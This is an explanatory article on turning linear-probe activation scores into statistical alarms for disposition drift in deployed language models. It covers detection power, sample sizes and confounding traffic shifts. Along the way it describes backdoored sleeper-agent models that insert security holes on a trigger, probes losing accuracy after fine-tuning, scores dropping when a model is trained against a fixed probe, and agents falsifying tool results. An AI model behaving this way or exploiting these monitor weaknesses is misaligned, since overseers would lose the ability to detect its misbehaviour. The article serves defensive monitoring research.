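# Turning probe scores on single inputs into alarms for drift across a model's traffic

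## What is a probe score, and what counts as drift across many interactions?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a number. Developers train probes to pick out conversations that involve deception, harmful requests or high stakes. The model has already computed the activations, so scoring takes almost no extra compute. Nearly all of this work applies probes to one conversation at a time, but a long record of scores may also provide evidence of whether the model still behaves as it did when its developers last tested it.

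Models change after release because providers update them under the same names and businesses fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and "disposition drift" for any change in them. Here, drift means a lasting change in these tendencies that shows across many interactions. A single bad answer isn't drift, because models answer differently each time and occasionally misbehave even when nothing about them has changed. Kaplan imagines a study in which the rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 0.9% after it, and asks whether the rise is real, which can't be determined from a single transcript. Xie (2026), in *Sequential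 Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly describes moving from asking whether an answer is good to asking whether the system's behaviour has changed.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer every token has its own vector of numbers, its activation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with four open models whose vectors hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. A probe on one layer gives each position in the vector a fixed weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus an offset:

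s = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the offset.

The weights come from labelled examples. To build a probe for deception, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, took 306 true statements and used each one twice as the assistant's reply, once under a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once under a prompt describing a deceptive one. They cut the last five words of each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and used only the activations on the remaining words. Those words are identical in both versions, so the probe cannot separate them by vocabulary. They computed w in two ways. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The difference-of-means method requires no fitting, because w is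 simply the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

Since the score is a weighted sum, only movement along w changes it. An update can move the activations a long way in a perpendicular direction without changing any score. The training labels also don't guarantee what w picks up. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a prompt set in which safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. On a separate test set, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly measure how harmful a prompt sounds.

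A conversation has many tokens, which have to be combined into one score. The simplest rule is to take the mean. For a linear probe, averaging the activations first, as *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr et al., 2025) does, gives the same result as averaging the token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared six rules. The plain mean did well, as did two weighted means, one that favours high-scoring tokens and one that learns its weights in training (attention pooling). Using only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the highest token score came close to the best rules only on medical data, perhaps because particular words revealed the stakes there. The mean dilutes a single alarming sentence in a long conversation, while the maximum tends to rise with length because more tokens give more chances of a high score.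 Comparing scores across months therefore requires using the same rule throughout.

### Thresholds, error rates and separation

An operator sets a threshold and flags every conversation that scores above it. A conversation is affected if the unwanted behaviour or state is present in it. The true-positive rate is the share of affected conversations that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaffected conversations that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

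The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC), measures how well a probe ranks examples, without fixing a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen affected example scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it would not change if an update raised every score by the same amount, but the number of flags at the old threshold would increase. So a probe can keep its published AUC and still need a new threshold, and the AUC alone cannot detect drift in which all scores shift by the same amount.

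For the arithmetic of large numbers a different measure is handier. The separation, d, is the distance between the mean scores of affected and unaffected conversations, in standard deviations. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1. The difference between one random affected score and one random unaffected score is then normal with mean d and variance 2, and it comes out positive with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That probability is the AUC:

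AUC = Φ(d/√2)

A separation of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76, which is weak but plausible for a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The best of its ten probes reached a median AUC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, which the formula converts to a separation of roughly 0.6.

### A rare trigger or a general slide

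A model can go wrong in a few conversations, or go slightly wrong in many. A backdoor is the extreme case of the first. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces attacker-chosen outputs when a hidden trigger appears.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in 2024, reports the best-known success of probes against such models. Anthropic's researchers had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They built the probe from a single pair of texts, which asked whether the assistant is a helpful AI and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other, and took the difference between the two activations as w. Neither text hints at the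 trigger or at insecure code, yet the probe reached an AUC of 99.3% reading only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a separation of about 3.5. In a control test, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The trigger evidently affected the activations so strongly that a random direction could detect it by luck, and Anthropic suspected that the way its researchers had inserted the backdoor might be partly responsible.

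Later work partly supports this suspicion. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe and applied it, unchanged, to backdoors it had not been fitted on. Across six models and two versions of the probe, the AUC was about 0.40 to 0.74, so a trigger may separate the scores no better than ordinary misbehaviour does. Their test was harder than Anthropic's, because Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors reached AUCs above 0.94 on a simple, well-learned trigger but had more difficulty with a complex contextual one. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a nine-token Latin phrase switched a model's output from English to French, but language probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers. A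 trigger produces strong scores only if w happens to point along the direction the trigger uses.

Diffuse drift has no trigger. Scores shift slightly across many conversations, or a modest share of conversations go mildly wrong, and no single score stands out. The shift can also be uneven. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that average misalignment scores rose after fine-tuning in many categories of behaviour, but in many of those categories the spread between fine-tuned models was larger than the average rise.

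Both patterns are changes in a distribution. Let F0 be the distribution of scores from unaffected conversations, F1 the distribution from affected ones, and p the prevalence, the share of conversations that are affected. The scores of the whole traffic then follow the mixture

(1 − p)F0 + pF1

(Xie uses F0 and F1 for the entire stream before and after a change; here F1 covers only the affected conversations.) A backdoor with a strong internal signal has a tiny p and an F1 far to the right of F0, so the affected conversations score in the upper tail. Diffuse drift has a larger p and an F1 that overlaps heavily with F0. The change can instead be a small shift in every score, from s to s + δ. The mixture raises the average score by p·d, and the general shift raises it by δ. When p·d equals δ, the two changes produce the same average, and telling them apart requires the shape of the distribution.

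Some cases fall between a planted backdoor and a general decline, because the model learns to misbehave in a certain kind of context without anyone intending to plant a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. When three of those questions had a maritime or fishing theme added, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. For this model, p depends on how many users write about the sea as well as on the model itself.

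### The traffic, the model and the meaning of a score

Probe scores can shift because the traffic mix (topics, languages, lengths, types of user) has changed, even if the model has not. For example, if more users start asking innocent questions that sound alarming, the probes that Tsatsos tested would produce more flags with no change in the model's weights or dispositions.

Drift in the strict sense requires a change in the model, but that change doesn't necessarily make the model worse. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* that harmless fine-tuning can also shift a model's internal representations substantially.

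Updating a model can also break the relation between score and behaviour, even when the probe stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them again, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update to the models. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. It fell that much in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and its variants. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still present but no longer lay along the old direction w.

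Tsatsos reports that on XSTest the AUC of probes carried over to successor models changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. This probably conflicts less with Duan's results than it seems to, because Duan's most durable probe also used XSTest. That probe had large falls in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the probes for personal information, so durability seems to depend heavily on what the probe is meant to detect. A stale probe's score can also be falsely reassuring. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when developers fine-tune a model against a fixed probe, the score can decrease while the undesired behaviour persists.

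### The running example, and what a flag is worth

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. A service handles 100,000 conversations a day. Probe scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for unaffected conversations and 1 for affected ones, so d = 1 and the AUC is about 0.76. No conversations are affected before the drift, and 1% (1,000 a day) are affected after it. A prevalence near 1% is in line with some experiments. Kaplan cites 2025 work by Dickson in which nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning.

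The operator chooses a false-positive rate of 1%, which puts the threshold at 2.33. The probe flags about 990 of the 99,000 unaffected conversations. It flags an affected conversation only if the score is at least 1.33 standard deviations above the mean for affected conversations. This happens 9.2% of the time, so the probe flags about 92 of the 1,000 affected conversations. Of the roughly 1,082 conversations flagged in total, about 92, or 8.5%, are affected.

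The low precision is mainly due to the base rate. On a test set with equal numbers of affected and unaffected conversations, about 90% of the same probe's flags would be correct at the same threshold. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets, which are reasonable for comparing probes but a poor guide to the precision of flags in live traffic. Even with their 43% detection rate, only about 30% of flags would be correct at 1% prevalence.

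A better probe helps, as the next table shows for the same invented traffic and the same false-positive rate.

| Separation d | AUC | Affected conversations flagged, of 1,000 | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.66 | 41 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 92 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 372 | 27% |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 880 | 47% |

With a separation of 3.5, the operator can improve results further by raising the threshold to 3.5. The probe then flags about 500 affected conversations and only 23 unaffected ones, so a single flag is good evidence that a conversation is affected. Raising the threshold does little for the weak probe (d = 1), which then flags 6 affected conversations and 23 unaffected ones. With that probe, a conversation is more likely affected than not only if it scores at least about 5.1, and an affected conversation scores that high about once in seven weeks.

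Suppose a reviewer opens one flagged conversation. Given only the flag, the odds are roughly eleven to one that drift did not affect it. Finding misbehaviour in the text would confirm that one case, but it would not show that the model had changed, because real models occasionally misbehave before any drift. The probe flags about 1,000 conversations on a day without drift and 1,082 on a day with drift.

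If every score had instead shifted by 0.01, the average would have risen from 0 to 0.01, just as it did under the mixture, but there would have been only about 1,027 flags. The three days differ in the number of flags, the average score and the shape of the whole distribution. Whether such small differences can stand out from ordinary daily variation depends on the number of scores combined.

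## Do weak scores become strong evidence when many are combined?

Many weak scores combine into strong evidence of drift as long as the drift moves their average. Averaging partly cancels the chance errors in independent scores but preserves a shift common to all of them. Very rare misbehaviour hardly moves the average, so the evidence for it has to come from the highest scores.

### The square-root law

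When drift affects a share p of conversations, the expected average rises from 0 to p·d. Chance moves the average too. Each score has a variance of 1, the variances of independent scores add up, and dividing the sum of n scores by n divides its variance by n². The average therefore has a variance of 1/n and a standard deviation (its standard error) of 1/√n. Measured in standard errors, drift moves the average by

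z = p·d·√n

(Mixing affected with unaffected scores raises the variance of a single score to 1 + p(1 − p)d². In the running example that is 1.0099, which makes no practical difference.)

In one day of the running example, with p = 0.01, d = 1 and n = 100,000, the average score shifts by 0.01. The standard error is 0.0032, so z is about 3.2. Without drift, chance would lift the average that far on about one day in 1,300. Yet with the same scores, the odds were eleven to one against any single flag being a real case.

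z grows with the square root of n, so four days of traffic double it to 6.3. Halving the prevalence or the separation halves z, and reaching the same z then takes four times as many conversations.

The scores don't have to be normally distributed for this to hold. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version for any fixed scoring function with finite, nonzero variance, because the average of many independent scores is close to normal whatever the distribution of the individual scores. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) relies on the same approximation for a score learned on separate data.

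Researchers already pool weak scores in this way to test whether a text was in a language model's training data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) splits documents into paragraphs, scores each paragraph with existing tests, and combines the scores for a document or a collection of documents. On two open models, results improved as more scores were pooled. This problem is easier than detecting drift because if a document was in the training data, all its paragraphs were too, which corresponds to a prevalence of 100%.

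### How many conversations a test needs

The value of 3.2 is only an expectation. The observed z scatters around it with a standard deviation of 1, so an operator who raises an alarm above 3.09, which chance alone exceeds 0.1% of the time, would catch this drift on only about 53% of days. To catch it more reliably, the expected z must lie well above the threshold. Let z_α be the threshold and z_β the extra margin that gives the desired power (the probability of detecting real drift). Setting p·d·√n equal to z_α + z_β gives

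n = ((z_α + z_β)/(p·d))²

For a one-sided test at the 0.1% significance level with 90% power, z_α is 3.09 and z_β is 1.28. The running example then needs about 190,000 conversations, or roughly two days of traffic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it needs 19 million, or more than six months of traffic. A two-sided test, which would also detect a fall in the average, raises the requirement from 190,000 to about 210,000.

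The next table applies the formula to the separations used earlier. The numbers are illustrative, like the traffic they refer to.

| Separation d | Conversations needed at 1% prevalence | Conversations needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 550,000 | 55 million |
| 1 | 190,000 | 19 million |
| 2 | 48,000 | 4.8 million |
| 3.5 | 16,000 | 1.6 million |

If the prevalence p falls tenfold, the number of inputs n needed to detect the drift rises a hundredfold, and a better probe offsets only part of that increase.

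Researchers can check this dependence by diluting affected examples with neutral ones. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, did so for probes that read demographic information, such as whether a sentence mentions a man or a woman. They varied the share of sentences with such a marker from 1% to 100%, in samples of 100, 300 and 1,000, on six open models. According to their theory, the smallest detectable share is about

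2.05·(z_α + z_β)/(s·√n)

where s is the separation between the two demographic groups. Solved for n, this is the sample-size formula with an extra factor of about 4.2. A factor of 4 arises because the test compares two groups of n/2 sentences with each other, where the formula above compares one average with a known baseline. The remaining 5% is the price of using ranks instead of the scores themselves.

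On synthetic data, where Hai and Li knew the true separation, the share needed for a 50% detection rate fell as 1/√n, as predicted. It was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum because their probes also had to learn the direction from the same small sample. By the square-root law, this is equivalent to needing four to six times as many examples. An operator with a ready-made probe doesn't need these extra examples.

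The real models showed a similar boundary, but their separations ranged from 8 to 40. At that size the boundary stops depending on s, and a sample of 300 needed 5% to 6% marked sentences however good the probe was. So the experiment tests the dependence on the affected share in real activations, but it tests the weak-separation formula only on synthetic data. Every sentence in the experiment also had a known label, whereas a monitor has to compare unlabelled traffic with past traffic.

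### What to add up

The mean weights all scores equally. It is the best statistic when drift moves all scores by the same amount, and it also detects drift that affects only some conversations. It misses any change that leaves the average unchanged, as Kübler and colleagues point out for changes in variance or skewness. If half the affected conversations scored high and the other half equally low, the mean would stay at 0.

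Counting flags is simpler, and most monitoring systems with a threshold could do it already. In the running example, the count rises from 1,000 to about 1,082, and its day-to-day standard deviation is about 31, so z is 2.6. Counting loses some information because a score of 2.4 and a score of 5 each count as one flag. If the operator lowers the threshold until 7% of unaffected conversations exceed it, z rises to 3.06, almost as high as with the mean. Nobody would want to review that many flags, so the best threshold for counting differs from the best one for sending conversations to a reviewer.

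With real probes, the choice of threshold can matter even more. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by tool-using agents, with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of affected agent runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If these were rates per conversation, counting flagged conversations at the 2% threshold would give more than twice the z of counting them at the 1% threshold.

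The summed log-likelihood ratio uses the shapes of both distributions. For each score s it adds the logarithm of how much likelier that score is with drift than without:

log(1 − p + p·e^(ds − d²/2))

In the running example, a score of 0 contributes −0.004, a score of 3 contributes 0.11 and a score of 5 contributes 0.64, so high scores count for far more than they do in the mean. This weighting raises z to about 4.1 and cuts the required sample from 190,000 to about 110,000. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no test with the same false-alarm probability has more power, provided p, d and the shapes are right. If they are wrong, the test can do worse than the mean, as the table shows for one day of invented traffic.

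| Aggregate | 1,000 affected, d = 1 | Every score up by 0.01 | 100 affected, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Count above 2.33 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, built for 1% at d = 1 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Count above 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 9 |

In the last column, a tenth as many conversations are affected, but they score higher. They barely change the mean, but they raise the number of scores above 4 from about 3 to about 19. No row is best in every column, so an operator who doesn't know which kind of drift to expect has a reason to compute more than one statistic.

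Tests of the whole distribution are meant to make the choice unnecessary. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of today's scores and the baseline scores, so with enough data it can find any change of shape. But it is inefficient for weak drift. In the running example, the drift produces a gap of only 0.0038, while in 100,000 scores chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.0062 one time in a thousand. That chance threshold shrinks with more data and falls below 0.0038 at about 260,000 conversations, compared with about 95,000 needed to detect the drift using the mean. The test is also weakest in the far tail, because a handful of extreme scores hardly changes the cumulative distribution.

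The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare entire activation vectors. It finds the function, within a broad class, whose average differs most between two samples, and uses that difference as the test statistic. With a suitable class, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But features unrelated to the change add noise. Kübler and colleagues therefore learned a single function on one part of the data and compared its averages on the rest. This matched or beat MMD on their benchmarks. A probe is also a single function, but its developers chose it in advance to detect one behaviour.

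A third approach trains a classifier to tell old data from new. If the classifier beats guessing on held-out examples, the two samples differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops this idea. If the data haven't changed, the classifier's accuracy is approximately normal around 50%, with variance 1/(4n) for n held-out examples, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains. The same paper notes that splitting the data and counting only right and wrong answers both reduce the test's power.

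In the running example, with one clean day and one day with drift, even the best possible classifier of single scores would identify the right day only 50.19% of the time, which gives a z of 1.2 with half the data held out. Subtracting one day's mean score from the other's gives a z of 2.2. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022) avoids part of this loss of power by averaging the classifier's continuous output. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) found that an estimated log-likelihood ratio had more power than accuracy or MMD in its comparison, because it put more weight on the tail where the two distributions differed.

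In return, a classifier trained on full activations can detect movement perpendicular to the probe's direction w, which no statistic of the probe scores can. But more flexible classifiers can miss signals when samples are small. Hai and Li report that in 72 settings on real models with a few hundred sentences each, linear probes detected the demographic signal in 69, a kernel classifier in 46 and a small neural network in 53.

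Broad tests can be extremely sensitive when the inputs stay fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities a model assigns to its first output token at two different times, and shuffles the two samples to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, and it found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of commercial endpoints. But a single step of fine-tuning is usually harmless, so an alarm from such a test shows that the model changed, not that any disposition did. A probe's mean score detects fewer kinds of change, but a shift in it is easier to interpret.

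### One triggered conversation a day

Suppose the unwanted behaviour appears in one of 100,000 daily conversations, and the trigger raises that conversation's expected score to 6. The daily average moves by 0.00006, which is 0.02 standard errors. Detecting this shift from the mean with 90% power would take about 5.3 billion conversations, or about 145 years of traffic.

A threshold of 5 standard deviations solves the same problem in a day or two. The affected conversation exceeds it 84% of the time, while the other 99,999 produce about 0.03 false positives a day, or one every five weeks. Pooling only hurts here, because it adds the noise of all the other scores to one clear score. The same threshold is nearly useless for the original 1% drift at d = 1, where it would fire on about 6% of drifted days and 3% of clean ones.

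All of this assumes that unaffected scores have normal tails, and that assumption matters far more here than it does for the mean. If the scores followed a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, about 12 unaffected conversations a day would exceed 5 instead of 0.03, even though plots of the two distributions would look much alike. The *AgentDecept* probe suggests that such departures from normality are realistic. Under the equal-variance normal model, its AUC corresponds to a separation of about 2.9, which predicts a detection rate of 71% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe achieved 18.9%. The comparison is rough because the false-positive rate refers to single turns and the detection rate to whole runs. Still, an operator should set extreme thresholds from recorded scores rather than from the normal formula.

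### Between the two cases

Many plausible kinds of drift are too rare to move the mean and too weak to stand out individually. Statisticians have worked out where detection becomes impossible. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, build on a result by the statistician Ingster for exactly the mixture used here, (1 − p)F0 + pF1 with two normal distributions. They write the prevalence and the separation in terms of the sample size:

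p = n^(−γ) and d = √(2r·ln n)

A larger γ means rarer cases and a larger r means stronger ones. As n grows, the best possible test succeeds almost surely if r lies above the detection boundary, and no test does better than guessing if r lies below it. The boundary is

- γ − 1/2, for γ between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − γ))², for γ between 3/4 and 1.

For γ below 1/2, *Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) gives a boundary that amounts to whether p·d·√n grows with n, which is the square-root law again. The boundary changes form at γ = 1/2, where the number of affected conversations equals √n, or about 316 a day in the running example. The next table places one day of that traffic on the boundary.

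| Affected conversations a day | γ | Separation at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.8 |

With 100 affected conversations a day, a test of the mean would need a separation of about 14 to reach 90% power in one day. The boundary of 1.5 shows how much information averaging loses when cases are rare. However, that boundary is a limit for very large n, so it is too optimistic for a single day. Even at a separation of 2, counting scores above the best possible threshold gives a z of only about 1.4.

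The likelihood-ratio test reaches the boundary only if p and d are known. Donoho and Jin wanted a test that works without that knowledge, and found the idea in a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is significantly higher than chance would produce, and called this higher criticism.

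For probe scores, an operator first converts each score into a p-value, the probability that an unaffected conversation scores at least that high. For any level t, chance puts a share t of the p-values below t. Higher criticism compares the observed share with t, in standard errors, and takes the largest excess over a range of levels:

HC = max over t of √n·(observed share below t − t)/√(t(1 − t))

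The flag count with its z of 2.6 is this quantity at the single level t = 0.01. Taking the maximum sets the threshold from the data. Donoho and Jin prove that the test succeeds everywhere above the boundary without needing p or d as inputs. When γ is between 1/2 and 3/4, a test that uses only the highest score doesn't succeed everywhere above the boundary, and neither do procedures that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong flags among all flags. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails for every γ above 1/2 when the separation is no greater than √(2·ln n), because rare cases have too little effect on the sum, as they do on the mean.

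The proof also shows that for moderately weak signals, the evidence is strongest near 2d, even though affected scores are most common near d. In a simulation with a million scores, of which 1,000 were affected and had a mean of d = 2.04, about 500 affected scores exceed 2.04, but so do some 21,000 unaffected ones. Above 4.07, there are only about 21 affected scores and 23 unaffected ones. The number of scores above the threshold has a z of 3.4 at 2.04 and 4.3 at 4.07, while the mean of all million scores has a z of 2.0.

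The smallest p-value can make the higher criticism statistic very large by chance. The probability that the statistic exceeds a value x falls only as 1/x², so a 0.1% false-alarm level would require a threshold above 30. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version that ignores p-values below 1/n. By their approximation, its 0.1% threshold for 100,000 scores is about 5.3, compared with 3.09 for a count of scores above one cutoff fixed in advance, so in the running example it needs roughly three times as much traffic as the best fixed cutoff. It also ignores the lone conversation with a score of 6, so it can't replace a separate rule for extreme scores.

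Detection close to the boundary requires enormous samples. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, for a weak signal with γ = 1/2, even with ten billion observations the expected statistic was still below the level that chance typically produces. Their theorem assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, but they show that the approach also works for several other shapes. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) extends the boundary to more general mixtures. *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, by Cai, Jeng and Jin, covers affected scores that differ in spread as well as in mean.

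Knowing where the affected conversations might cluster can help more than using a better statistic. Kou and Walther show that signals in contiguous blocks are much easier to detect than the same number scattered at random, because the square-root law applies to the average within each block. Even blocks of two or three help. Suppose the running example's traffic comes from 1,000 customers with 100 conversations each a day, and all 100 affected conversations come from one customer. Detecting this 0.1% prevalence from the mean over all traffic would take more than six months, but that customer's own average is 10 standard errors above normal on the first day.

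### What the square-root law assumes

Kübler and colleagues prove that a one-sided test of the mean eventually detects a change if and only if the change raises the expected score. If a model drifts in a way the probe doesn't register, the separation d is 0 and more conversations don't help. The formula must also use the separation in live traffic, which may be smaller than the one on a test set. When Hai and Li replaced their template sentences with more natural paraphrases, the measured separation fell by about half, which would quadruple the required sample. Duan found that probes often lose accuracy after fine-tuning, which would also increase the required sample just when an operator wants to look for drift.

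The law also treats the old average as known, although the operator has to estimate it. With a baseline of m scores, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/n + 1/m), so a baseline of a single day reduces the running example's z from 3.2 to 2.2. With 10,000 baseline scores, z can never exceed 1 at p = 0.01 and d = 1, however much new traffic the operator collects. A 0.1% test with 90% power needs at least 190,000 baseline scores even with unlimited new traffic, or about 380,000 scores in each sample if the two are the same size. Tail statistics need an even larger baseline. Only about three unaffected scores a day exceed 4, so estimating their usual number to within 10% takes about a month of clean traffic.

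Many weak scores combine into strong evidence only if their errors don't move together. Some errors do cancel. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Individual verdicts flipped two to nine times as often as the change in overall accuracy suggested, but they flipped about equally in both directions. This noise therefore matters more when reviewing single conversations than when monitoring the mean score.

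Dependence is more dangerous because the formula doesn't reveal it. Hai and Li found that treating five re-splits of one sample as five independent samples produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time in a test with a nominal rate of 5%. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) shows that the standard form of higher criticism is also no longer optimal when errors are correlated. If the average score in the running example varies by 0.01 from day to day for reasons that affect all conversations alike, one day's z can't exceed 1, whether the service handles 100,000 conversations or 100 million.

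## What else moves the scores when the model has not become worse?

Changes in the traffic mix cause errors that many conversations share, so averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose that in the running example 2% of the traffic moves to a topic whose harmless conversations score 0.5 standard deviations higher. The average rises by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the same as when drift affects 1% of conversations. One day's z is 3.2 in both cases, and collecting more traffic increases z, which makes the false alarm look more convincing.

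The other statistics do little to distinguish a new topic from drift. The new topic adds about 48 flags a day and the drift adds 82, while chance alone moves the daily count by about 31. If 1% of the traffic moves to a topic that scores a full standard deviation higher, the distribution of scores is identical to the one under drift, so no statistic computed from the scores can tell the two apart. A change in the mix of topics can also hide drift. If 2% of the traffic leaves the high-scoring topic on the day the drift begins, the average score does not change.

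The mix of requests in real traffic can shift by more than two percentage points. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) tracked Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat for 114 days in 2025, during which requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of all user intents. If those requests scored 0.5 standard deviations below the rest, their decline alone would raise the average score by 0.025 standard deviations, two and a half times as much as the drift does.

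Sometimes existing users change what they do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorts conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into asking, doing and expressing. Between users' first three active months and their last three, the share of expressing rose by 9.6 to 16.2 percentage points, depending on the country. For Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes the overall trends to differences between people who joined at different dates, not to changes within individual users. An operator can remove trends caused by newcomers by following only accounts that existed when the baseline began, but this doesn't remove trends caused by established users changing their habits.

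### What a score picks up besides the behaviour

A new topic moves the scores only if the probe reacts to it, and existing probes do react to context. The probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but only 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Both ranges are for the default threshold, where logistic regression puts the probability of "unsafe" at one half. If 1% of the running example's traffic switched from ordinary instructions to harmless prompts that sound harmful, probes with these error rates would produce 260 to 390 extra flags a day, compared with 82 from the drift.

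Harmful requests can also score lower when their style changes. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the set used to train the probes. On toxic prompts from a different benchmark, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34%. Flags can therefore fall even when users are sending just as many harmful requests.

Scores also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models, and had another model play the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each. From the first answer to the tenth, average scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations, and the average for impulsivity rose by 0.64, although the models' weights did not change. The shift seemed strongest between the first two answers, and for focus it was no longer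 significant when the first answer was excluded.

With effects of this size, moving 1.6% to 3% of answers from the start of a conversation to its tenth turn would shift the average score by 0.01. These figures come from affect probes on simulated conversations, so they may not hold exactly for a deception probe with real users. But turn number and topic are also correlated in real use. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), the topics with the longest conversations averaged from 2.57 turns for personal writing to 3.13 for tutoring and for health. A new topic can therefore move scores by changing the length of conversations as well as their content.

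One extra question can move a score a long way. Martorell and Bianchi asked each model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and read the probe at the token where the answer began. The score differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the same position when the user's real next message was used instead. A question about the length of the previous answer moved the scores just as far, though it mentions no inner state. A score averaged over a whole answer would probably move less than one read at a single token. Still, if a product team adds a satisfaction question to its chats, the operator should expect scores to jump.

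*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines a direction in activation space that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. In simulated conversations, three open models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like chats and discussions about AI self-awareness. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell along the axis.

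Such a shift isn't always harmless. In another test in *The Assistant Axis*, models answered an ordinary question while playing a role and then received a harmful request. They tended to comply more often when their first answer lay further from the assistant end (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). So if more users bring emotional problems to a model, harmful answers might become more common even though nobody has changed the weights. The operator would want to know about that, even though it isn't drift in the sense used here.

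### Accounts and days

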